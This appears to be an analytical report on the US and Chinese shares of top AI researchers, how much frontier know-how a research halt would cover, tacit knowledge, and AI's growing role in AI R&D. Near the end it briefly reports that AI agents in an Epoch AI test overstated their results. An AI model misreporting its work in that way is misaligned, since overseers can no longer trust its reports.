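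The two counts differ most on the share of researchers of Chinese origin, which is 51% in The Economist's count and 57% in the Carnegie study. All four of The Economist's workplace and origin shares, American as well as Chinese, are lower, at 89% to 94% of the Carnegie figures. Over-representation of Chinese graduates in the Carnegie sample would explain the gap in Chinese origin, but not the lower American shares. All four shares would be lower if The Economist had been unable to determine where up to a tenth of its authors came from or worked, but had kept them in the total. Its chart does include an entry marked "NA", whereas the Carnegie study dropped everyone with an incomplete history.

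Whatever the cause, it barely affects the comparison between the two countries. China has about 1.19 top researchers for every one in the United States by the Carnegie count and 1.16 by The Economist's. These ratios are close even though the two studies have different samples and weaknesses.

### How many researchers a halt would reach

A halt in the United States alone would stop about a third of top researchers (34% by the Carnegie count, 32% by The Economist's). A halt in China alone would stop about 40%. A halt in both countries would stop 75% by the Carnegie count or 69% by The Economist's.

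The share of leading researchers that a halt in America alone would cover has fallen quickly, from 59% in 2019. The share that a joint halt with China would cover has barely changed, from 70% in 2019 to 74% in 2022 and 75% in 2025, because America's share shrank by roughly as much as China's grew. The Economist calculates that, if the trend of the past decade continues, researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. If the joint share stayed the same, a halt in America alone would then cover only a quarter of leading researchers. Such trends seldom continue undisturbed, but nothing in the data suggests that an American halt would cover more researchers if it came later.

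Under a joint halt, the remaining quarter of researchers would be spread thinly. Europe has 7% of the total, South Korea 5%, Britain and Singapore 3% each, and all other countries about 8%. If the Carnegie study did assign people to their employer's home country, some of those it counts as American work in London or Zurich, and whether an American law reached them would depend on how it treated American companies' foreign offices.

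These percentages don't measure *K*, the share of frontier know-how, because they miss experienced people in labs that publish little. The Economist adds that Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS. Academics in China often need top-conference papers for promotion, and the country's open-source culture may encourage its developers to publish.

Stricter definitions of "top" have also favoured the United States. According to ITIF, 57% of researchers whose papers were among the few chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2022 worked in the United States, compared with 42% in MacroPolo's wider sample, and fewer than 12% worked in China. Nobody has published the same breakdown for 2025. China's share of these researchers has probably grown, but the American share of frontier know-how is probably still well above a third. The figure for a joint halt depends less on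 the definition, because shifting share from China to the United States doesn't change their combined total.

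## Who builds frontier models in American and Chinese labs

About a third of the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States earned their first degree in China. The share inside OpenAI or Anthropic could be quite different, because many of their staff publish nothing. A frontier model also takes hundreds of people to build, compared with a handful for a conference paper. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

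Labs seldom reveal where their researchers come from, so outsiders list the people who work at a lab or on a model and look up each person's background. The most informative lists cover parts of Meta and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

### How outsiders compile a roster

The author list of a model's technical report is a good place to start, because the lab decided who belonged on it. These lists are long and include people with very different jobs. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 197 authors on DeepSeek's report on its V3 model. The report credits 148 of them for research and engineering, 30 for data annotation (labelling examples for the model to learn from), 17 for business and compliance, and two for a mixture. The annotation, business and compliance staff make up nearly a quarter of the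 list and may know little about how to train a model.

A lab can also change whom it credits. DeepSeek's first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors and separately listed 53 contributors in jobs such as annotation and design. Forty of those contributors became authors on later papers, so DeepSeek's author lists grew partly because it credited more people. Some reports are more helpful because they rank contributions. The report on R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, names 18 core contributors and 176 others.

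Journalists also use lists that companies announce or employees leak. These lists are short and recent, but they go out of date within weeks. In 2025, for example, several people supposedly left TBD Lab, a small group inside Meta's AI organisation. According to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, two of them had never started there and others had worked elsewhere in the organisation.

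Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, to find out where people studied and worked. OpenAlex reconstructs a person's career from the institutions listed on their papers. It misses jobs that produced no paper and can merge the records of two people with the same name.

Chinese names are easy to mix up in Latin letters because many different characters share a spelling. For example, two AI researchers whose names differ by one character in Chinese are both called Yao Shunyu in English. One left Anthropic for Google in 2025, as Metz and Tan (2025) report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The other left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA.

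Guessing people's origins from their names or faces is the least reliable method. When OpenAI presented its image generator Images 2.0 in an April 2026 livestream, social media users remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around chief executive Sam Altman were ethnically Chinese, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).

### Meta's superintelligence team

In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a lab that would try to build AI more powerful than the human brain and named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a company memo that Metz and Tan describe.

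A month later, a user of the social network X posted a summary of what was supposedly the full team of 44, crediting an anonymous Meta employee. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* repeats the summary's percentages, which work out to about 22 people from China, 33 first-generation immigrants (including those from China) and 33 people with doctorates. About 18 had come from OpenAI, nine from Google DeepMind and seven from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake.

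The leaked figures deserve some caution. According to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta had reportedly poached up to ten people from OpenAI, well short of 18. Both numbers could be right if some of the team had left OpenAI for other jobs before joining Meta. The summary also does not define "from China".

NDTV's *List of 44 people in Meta's Superintelligence team revealed* found only two researchers of Indian origin. One of them, Trapit Bansal, has a degree from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts. If both are immigrants, that leaves about nine people from all other foreign countries. The published summaries do not show how many of those nine are European or Canadian.

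Meta's team is not a fair sample of American labs. The company hand-picked its members, many of them from one competitor, where some had probably worked together. Recruits often bring former colleagues, who may well have studied at the same universities, so a few early hires can shape a team's make-up. Meta's AI staff also seem to have included many Chinese speakers before this hiring spree. According to Metz and Tan, new arrivals in the AI division hear a joke that they should know two languages, Hack (Meta's in-house programming language) and Mandarin.

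But the lists are useful for estimating *K* because Meta wanted people who had recently built frontier models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and conference data don't capture that experience. In this small group, researchers from China seem to be at least as common as among NeurIPS authors in the US.

### Why the GPT-5 figure is so much lower

The Economist found that 15% of the 483 GPT-5 contributors, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This share is far below the 64% of Meta's first hires who were born in China and the 50% on the leaked list, but it counts degrees rather than birthplace, so it does not show that OpenAI employs few Chinese researchers.

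A degree from a Chinese institution is a narrower criterion than birth in China, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. If degrees identify 81% of Chinese immigrants at OpenAI, as they did for immigrants in Fry and Glennon's survey, the share from China would be

0.15 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 19%.

Who was counted probably matters more. The 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff, while 70% of Meta's 44 were researchers. The Economist does not report how many of the 483 had technical jobs. If three quarters did, as on DeepSeek's V3 report, and everyone from China was among them, the Chinese share of technical staff would be about 25%. If only half did, it would be about 37%. These are guesses, but they suggest that the Chinese share of the people who trained GPT-5 could easily be close to the third found among NeurIPS authors in America.

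The Economist may also have been unable to find everyone's education. If it kept such people in the total, they lowered the percentage.

Meta's 50% would still be higher, but it comes from only 44 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and for the 11 first hires it would be about 28 points. Chance and Meta's way of recruiting could explain the rest of the gap.

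OpenAI's credits also show that academic standing is a poor guide to who builds models. Zegart and Johnston looked up 265 people listed in OpenAI's report on o1, an earlier reasoning model. Other papers had cited their work an average of 4,403 times, but a few famous scientists raised that average. The median was 338, and half of those credited had modest publication records or hardly any.

### Other American labs and their founders

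No comparable count seems to exist for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, and nobody seems to have counted immigrants among the founders of frontier labs. The evidence for these groups is mostly individual careers.

*Pathways to AGI* traces several top researchers through Google Brain. Ilya Sutskever left to co-found OpenAI and later became its chief scientist. Dario Amodei joined in October 2015, left for OpenAI nine months later and then co-founded Anthropic. Chris Olah, whose work on what happens inside neural networks underlies much of Anthropic's safety research, took the same route after working at Google Brain from 2015 to 2018. Ashish Vaswani, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, left Google in 2021 and has since co-founded two companies.

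The trackers also define origin by the country of a person's first degree, which fits some founders badly. Sutskever was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and Canada, and took his first degree in Toronto, so a tracker would record Canada. Olah, who is Canadian, has no university degree and so would have no country of origin. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was born in South Africa but would count as American because his first degree is from the University of Pennsylvania. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, would also count as American. She co-founded World Labs, which the chip company AMD recently bought for $8.2 billion, according to 凤凰网.

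Immigrants have founded or co-founded several leading American AI companies. These famous cases don't show what share of founders are immigrants, because people remember the striking stories. Founders matter to a halt out of proportion to their number, because a founder who left might be able to raise money abroad and persuade a whole team to follow.

### Foreign-born staff and non-citizens

None of these rosters records citizenship. The "first-generation immigrants" on the leaked Meta list could be American citizens or people on temporary visas.

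On 12 June 2026, the American government issued an order restricting access to Anthropic's newest models, including for "foreign persons" inside the United States (Khawam and Schnabel 2026, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). American export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens, so a lab applying such a rule needs to know who has American citizenship or a green card, and a list of birthplaces would not help much.

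A lab's share of immigrants can be much higher than its share of foreign persons under export law. In a hypothetical lab where 75% of researchers are immigrants, as on the Meta list, 40% of those immigrants might have become citizens and another 30% might have permanent residence. Only the remaining 30% of immigrants, or 22.5% of all researchers, would be foreign persons.

The best public evidence on non-citizens covers whole companies. Meta received approval for around 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, more than any company except Amazon, according to Metz and Tan. H-1B holders are skilled workers on temporary visas, not citizens or permanent residents. But such totals usually include renewals and cover every kind of skilled job at Meta, so the number of visa holders who work on its frontier models is unknown.

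### The researchers behind DeepSeek

Outsiders know more about DeepSeek's staff than about any other Chinese lab's, because its papers name so many of them. In April 2025, Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, studied the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which Hoover published in June 2026, adds two more papers, on the models V3.2 and V4.

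| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known career history | 201 | 271 |
| Never at an institution outside China | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the traceable authors have spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. In the 2025 study, 98% had been at a Chinese institution at some point, and 171 of the 201 were at one that year. The largest group, 53 people, had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state organisation with many research institutes. Peking University followed with 21 and Tsinghua with 16.

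Of the 49 people with an American affiliation in the 2025 study, 31 had it for just one year, nine for two to four years and nine for five years or more. They were spread over 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had more than three of them. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and come back, and only seven had gone from China to America and stayed.

DeepSeek has also kept a stable core. Thirty-one people wrote all of its first five papers, and Zegart and Johnston call them the Key Team. In the 2026 study, 31 people were named on all seven papers. These should be the same people, since anyone who wrote all seven also wrote the first five, unless that study's stricter rules changed who counted as an author. Nearly all of them worked in research and engineering. Some may no longer work at DeepSeek, because its reports sometimes credit people who have already left. But a group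 with this much shared experience probably holds much of the company's tacit knowledge.

DeepSeek's Key Team had a median of 501 citations in 2025, compared with 338 for OpenAI's o1 team. Zegart and Johnston cite this gap in rejecting the common story that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young people. The later rise in citations is weaker evidence of experience because, as the Hoover Institution notes, it partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.

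### Namesakes in the DeepSeek data

OpenAlex appears to have merged some DeepSeek researchers with other people. About a dozen of the 65 American institutions are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Boston Children's Hospital and Pfizer. Two more are ORCID, which issues ID numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Software that reads papers automatically could easily mistake either for an employer.

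Other entries are also hard to believe. Four DeepSeek authors seem never to have studied or worked in China, although the company is Chinese. Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, appears to have moved back and forth between China and the United States, but public accounts mention only a Chinese education and a business career in Hangzhou.

The two studies also give different figures for the Key Team. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with known histories had never been at an institution outside China, but in the newer study only ten of the 31 had not. If these are the same people, at least four must have gained a foreign affiliation in little more than a year while also helping to write DeepSeek's papers, so a change in the database is a more likely explanation.

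These mistakes mostly make the team look more international than it is. If OpenAlex merges a DeepSeek engineer who never left China with an American cancer researcher of the same name, it records an American career for the engineer. It can also make the opposite mistake, because it misses foreign degrees and jobs that produced no papers. The 85 authors without a known history are another source of error. The 2025 study had ten such authors, most of them early in their careers, judging by their few papers, and they may have had little time to go abroad. On balance, the true share of DeepSeek authors who have never studied or worked outside China is probably somewhat above 53.5%.

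The Economist looked at degrees and found that none of R1's core contributors had one from outside China, a more extreme result than Hoover's. The two findings are compatible because a semester as a visiting student produces an affiliation but no degree. Daya Guo, one of the core contributors, has British and American affiliations in OpenAlex. The British one may be an error, since it is with Microsoft Research, which also has a large laboratory in Beijing.

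Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* treats DeepSeek's whole team as educated in China. That may be true of the people who led the work on R1, but the Hoover data do not show that it is true of everyone. The OpenAlex records do not show how many of the 80 people with American affiliations earned degrees in the United States.

### Why most of them "returned"

The Hoover Institution reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston had already concluded in 2025 that people who train in the United States "are not retained".

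The data cannot show how many Chinese researchers return from the United States, because they include only people who have worked on a DeepSeek paper. A Chinese student who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then joined OpenAI could not appear in them. Among Chinese researchers who have lived in the United States, a sample drawn from a Chinese lab will mostly capture those who returned, however many stayed. Measuring the return rate requires starting with people in the United States and tracking where they go. The Carnegie Endowment did this for 100 Chinese-origin researchers and found that 87 had stayed.

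The same problem affects the Hoover Institution's finding that the length of a stay in America did not predict whether someone returned. The finding also rests on only 13 people who had spent five or more years there. Even if they were a random sample, a return rate of about two thirds would have a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

Some of the 13 may be namesakes too. The 2025 study names three of the nine long-stayers it had found by then. One is Minghua Zhang, who was at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York for over a decade, but Stony Brook has an atmospheric scientist with that name. Another, Zhenda Xie, supposedly spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles and Optica, an optics society, which sounds like a physicist's career. The third appears only as "B. Zhang". With so few people,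 two or three wrong matches could change the result.

The finding that most DeepSeek authors have never left China does not have this problem, because it is about DeepSeek's staff, not everyone who trained abroad. It shows that a lab can come close to the frontier with a mostly home-grown team.

### Comparing the two sides

American labs depend on people from China more than DeepSeek depends on training in the United States. At least 15% of GPT-5's contributors, and perhaps a quarter to a third of those in technical jobs, came from China. So did about half of Meta's team. At DeepSeek, at most about 30% of traceable authors have any American affiliation. In the 2025 data, most stays in the United States lasted only a year, and some of the recorded affiliations belong to other people.

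The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek because it mostly covers where the American labs' researchers come from, but where DeepSeek's researchers have been. Almost none of DeepSeek's researchers come from the United States. China has few foreign AI researchers in general, although it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants over the past two years, as The Straits Times reports.

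The 80 authors with American affiliations could still matter to DeepSeek out of proportion to their number. The Hoover Institution describes them as the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. But this average is particularly unreliable. If OpenAlex merges a young DeepSeek engineer's record with that of an established American scientist, the engineer gains thousands of citations and is also counted in the American group. The 2025 study also gives medians, which are less sensitive to such errors. The American group still ranks higher, but the difference is much smaller, with a median of 565 citations compared with 249 for all authors.

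DeepSeek can also use American ideas without hiring anyone who has worked in America. Its models, for example, are transformers, a design that Google published in 2017. DeepSeek's home-grown staff shows that it does not need many people with American training, but not that it could have done as well without American research.

The difference in staff matters for a halt mainly because it affects where researchers could continue their work. An American halt would stop many researchers who speak Chinese, may have family in China and could work for labs there. Many of the people stopped by a Chinese halt would never have lived abroad, which would make it harder for them to continue elsewhere. But a lack of past moves is only weak evidence about what they would do if their work became illegal.

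### How typical DeepSeek is

There seem to be no equivalent studies of Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot or other Chinese labs. The known backgrounds of their leaders suggest that DeepSeek is more home-grown than some of these labs. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and Tencent's chief AI scientist came from OpenAI. But journalists notice prominent returnees, and a company with one in a senior role may have very few among its engineers.

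About one in six Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in China has a graduate degree from abroad, according to The Economist's figures. If R1's 18 core contributors had been drawn at random from that group, there would have been only about a 4% chance that none of them had such a degree. This rough comparison suggests that DeepSeek's core team is unusually home-grown, but the evidence is weak because the group is small and its members probably helped to recruit each other.

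The same comparison suggests that a large majority of staff at a typical Chinese lab also lack foreign degrees. DeepSeek is probably representative of other Chinese labs in that respect, but less so in how much it relies on a few senior people with American experience. Alibaba and Moonshot also publish technical reports with long author lists, so researchers could repeat the Hoover studies for them, preferably checking CVs by hand.

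ByteDance would be harder to study because it also has staff in the United States. KrASIA reports that the company has offices in San Jose and Seattle as well as Beijing, and that its recruiters at NeurIPS 2025 spoke to candidates in English and Chinese. Under an American halt, ByteDance could offer its US-based staff a transfer to Beijing.

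## Estimating how much frontier know-how one country holds

An American halt would stop about a third of the world's leading researchers, but the share of frontier know-how that other countries would then lack depends on how much of what those researchers know is also known elsewhere. If foreign labs already knew all of it, a halt would remove a lot of labour from the frontier but no know-how. If one American company of 200 people had the only reliable method for an essential step, foreign labs would have to find their own, even though 200 people would barely change a count of NeurIPS authors.

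Countries' shares of know-how therefore need not add up to 100%. Suppose two countries each hold 80% of what it takes to train a frontier model, and 60% is common to both. If one halts, the other lacks only 20%. The formula 1 − *K* + *KD* works only if *K* is that 20%, the part that nobody outside the halting country has. Someone who leaves with knowledge that foreign labs already have adds to their labor but not to their know-how.

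For the same reason, *K* for a joint halt can exceed the sum of the two national figures. Suppose 20% of know-how exists only in America, 5% only in China, and 35% in both countries but nowhere else. *K* is then 20% for an American halt and 5% for a Chinese one, but 60% for a joint halt.

### Taking an inventory

An analyst can start by listing the kinds of work that a frontier model requires. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides a frontier company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but an analyst could use a similar list to estimate how many labs know how to do each task. The table below illustrates the method with five broad specialisms. Its last two columns describe what is typical, and labs differ.

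| Specialism | What the work involves | What outsiders can usually learn | What labs tend to keep to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collecting, cleaning and mixing text, code and other data | General filtering methods, some open data sets | The exact mixture and what they tried before it |
| Large-scale training | Keeping one run stable on thousands of chips | Model designs, basic training software | Which warning signs matter, which settings failed |
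| Post-training | Making the model useful through further training | The main algorithms | The practice tasks, the grading, the order of the stages |
| Evaluation | Finding out whether a change helped | Public benchmarks | Tests that predict from a small model how a large one will behave |
| Infrastructure | Making chips, networks and storage work together | Manuals, open-source tools | Fixes for faults in their own data centres |

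The analyst then breaks each specialism into smaller pieces and checks whether each piece is published, unpublished but known to at least one lab outside the halting country, or known only to people in that country. Technical reports and downloadable models help with this, but they leave out most of a lab's secrets. People who have worked at labs in more than one country are probably the best source, if they are free to talk.

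Finally, the analyst estimates how long an outside lab that already has chips and experienced staff would need to rediscover the know-how it lacks. A new lab without either would take much longer, but it wouldn't be the one to continue frontier research.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the halting country employs half of the world's specialists in large-scale training. The analyst lists 40 things that a team has to know, of which 24 are published, ten are unpublished but known to at least one outside lab, and six are known only in the halting country. By simple count, outsiders lack six of the 40, or 15%.

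Four of the six missing pieces are settings that an outside lab could find through small experiments, at half a month each. The other two are ways to avoid faults that appear only in very large runs, and the lab would waste a three-month run on each fault before it found the solution. If it tackled the six problems one after another, it would need

4 × 0.5 + 2 × 3 = 8 months.

With enough staff and chips to work on all the problems at once, the lab would need only three months, the time the slowest one takes. If the lab would take 40 months to learn the whole specialism from nothing, one problem at a time, the missing part is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. Both 15% and 20% are far below the 50% you would get from a headcount.

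An engineer who moved to this lab and knew how to avoid both large-run faults would save it six of the eight months if it worked through its problems in turn, or two and a half of the three if it worked on them all at once. An engineer who knew only the four settings would save two months in the first case and nothing in the second, because the lab would still be waiting for its large runs. Similarly, an expert in data preparation won't get a model finished sooner if post-training is holding it up.

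One way to check such an estimate is to compare it with how far behind outside labs already are. If an inventory implied that Chinese labs needed five years to learn what they lack, that would be hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' expectation that the nearest one needs about six months. The check is loose, partly because the gap between models also depends on chips, and partly because following a leader is easier than continuing alone after the leader has stopped.

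The bigger weakness of an inventory is that it includes only what its compilers thought to list. They can easily miss tacit knowledge, so the best evidence of how much it matters comes from watching people try to work without it.

### What written instructions leave out

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build one. The device was neither big nor very expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins met nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

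One missing detail was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

The people who passed on the knowledge did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

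Who could pass on the skill matters for a halt. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. If AI is similar, a manager who has read every internal document may be much less useful to a foreign lab than an engineer who has seen a large training run through to the end. But the engineer might not have to emigrate. Visits and telephone calls were enough for eight of the twelve transfers in the study, and only the other four involved someone moving for a longer period.

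Collins acknowledges that this laser was probably an unusually good case for the argument, because the technique was new and experimental. The study also contains some evidence that outsiders can catch up by themselves. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. But Western scientists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. Because delays vary so widely, an analyst should ask how close outsiders already are before assuming any particular delay.

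### Nuclear weapons and the possibility of forgetting

Nuclear weapons are a closer match to frontier AI in cost and organisation. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, a later programme would partly have to reinvent the bomb. The study, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff and on the histories of the national programmes.

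| Programme | Start | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Over twenty scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known contact with experienced designers |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some shredded but legible Soviet notes |

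All the later programmes took longer than the first. The British one is the most relevant to researchers who leave during a halt, because it had experienced people as well as documents. Its veterans of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But they had worked in many parts of the laboratory, not all, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

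A lack of tacit knowledge was only one cause of delay. Britain had less money than the United States, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. The countries in the table also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken. A foreign AI lab's progress after a halt would be just as hard to interpret, since a lab could be slow because it lacked chips rather than know-how.

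Iraq began its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s and tried to make up for missing know-how by buying specialised furnaces, presses, measuring equipment and computer programs from Western companies. It still had no bomb by 1991, partly because an Israeli air raid disabled its reactor in 1981 and partly because it lacked skilled people.

Even the Americans underestimated the work. Their first plan for Los Alamos allowed for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory's technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the difficulty was in practical engineering, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles, and in combining the parts.

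Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a secret textbook and failed. The United States had roughly fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s, so a small group held much of this knowledge.

A pause can weaken such a group. During a three-year voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the others came to trust their computer models more. A later test showed that those models had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A country could therefore lose know-how during an AI halt even if nobody emigrated. But the loss that MacKenzie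 and Spinardi describe might take two generations, and few people propose an AI halt that long.

They also give reasons not to exaggerate how hard it is to build a bomb. Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, which saved them from abandoning the attempt too early. People can learn some of the same skills in related industries, such as nuclear power. A country that wanted only a crude bomb might avoid much of the difficulty.

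The best-known counterexample is an American experiment described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they produced a design. This shows how far public knowledge could take a few able people, but they did not have to build the weapon, which was the step that gave the British and Soviet teams the most trouble.

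### How well the comparison fits AI

Some features of frontier AI make the comparison reasonable. The largest training runs, like nuclear tests, are expensive and rare, so few people have seen many of them go wrong. Building a model takes several specialties, and a mistake in one can spoil good work in the others. Companies also publish papers for much the same reasons the laser builders did. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

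But software is much easier to copy than a physical device. Copies of a training program are identical, while bombs made from the same drawings could differ because of a new batch of material or a scratch. A departing researcher may not be able to take the program along, and it may still need changes to run well on another lab's chips. But once a foreign lab has the program, it doesn't need skilled workers to build it again.

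AI researchers also get quicker feedback than nuclear weapons designers. A nuclear explosion destroys the instruments closest to it, while AI researchers can record almost everything that happens inside a model during training. They can also repeat a small run hundreds of times, changing one setting each time. They should therefore be able to rebuild tacit knowledge faster, except where a problem appears only at the largest scale.

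The small size of successful AI teams is another reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors in total, while Los Alamos had 3,000 technical staff. If a few hundred people can cover all the necessary skills, a foreign lab can assemble them more easily than a country could staff a bomb programme.

Small teams are weaker evidence than they seem, however. DeepSeek buys its chips and builds on other people's designs, so its author list leaves out much of the labour behind its models. Small teams that tried and failed to reach the frontier are also much less well known. And while a small team makes lost know-how easier to rebuild, it also makes that know-how easier to move. If the 31 people who co-wrote all those papers hold much of the lab's tacit knowledge, a few departures could take a large part of it abroad.

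An outside lab would probably need longer than its written sources suggest. But a lab that already trains models close to the frontier is in a much better position than Britain was in 1947, so a delay of months seems more plausible than one of many years. This judgement is based on a few imperfect comparisons, and nobody has measured the delay.

### How know-how leaves without anyone emigrating

Foreign labs can learn from a country's researchers in several ways while those researchers stay at home:

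- Papers spread ideas to everyone at once. They often leave out the failed attempts and small adjustments that would save a reader the most time.
- Downloadable models let outsiders examine a finished design and train it further. They reveal much less about the data and the training runs that produced them.
- A lab can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The new model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities, but its makers don't learn how to build the original.
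- Staff who move between companies in the same country spread secrets among them. A foreign lab can then learn one company's methods by hiring from another, or through its own office in that country.

Some laser builders got useful help by telephone, so a team training an AI model might get it by video call. If a halt banned research at home but not paid advice to foreign labs, researchers could still share their know-how this way.

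These routes lower *K* before a halt begins by turning exclusive knowledge into shared knowledge, while labs raise it through new discoveries. A halt would largely stop the discoveries, but the papers and models already in circulation would remain available. *K* would therefore tend to fall during a halt, and someone who left in its third year would probably have less to offer than someone who left in its first month.

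### Know-how inside AI systems

AI systems may now hold some of the skill that once existed only in people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) took its figure from a securities filing. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web) gave a lower share earlier in the year.

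These shares make the effect on research look larger than it is. If the 26% took no time at all and the other 74% went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true factor could be higher. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the pace had doubled yet.

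AI has probably also made published work easier to use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and asked to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. This ability helps much less with frontier models, because the leading closed labs publish neither their training code nor their data.

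Research also requires people to choose what to try. The Next Web reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Inventing a new method seems to be harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as one people had recently developed. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents had not seen this method, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing in their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method,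 so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

AI does better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. These results may differ from Epoch AI's partly because the researchers had at most eight hours each, whereas Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished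 research project.

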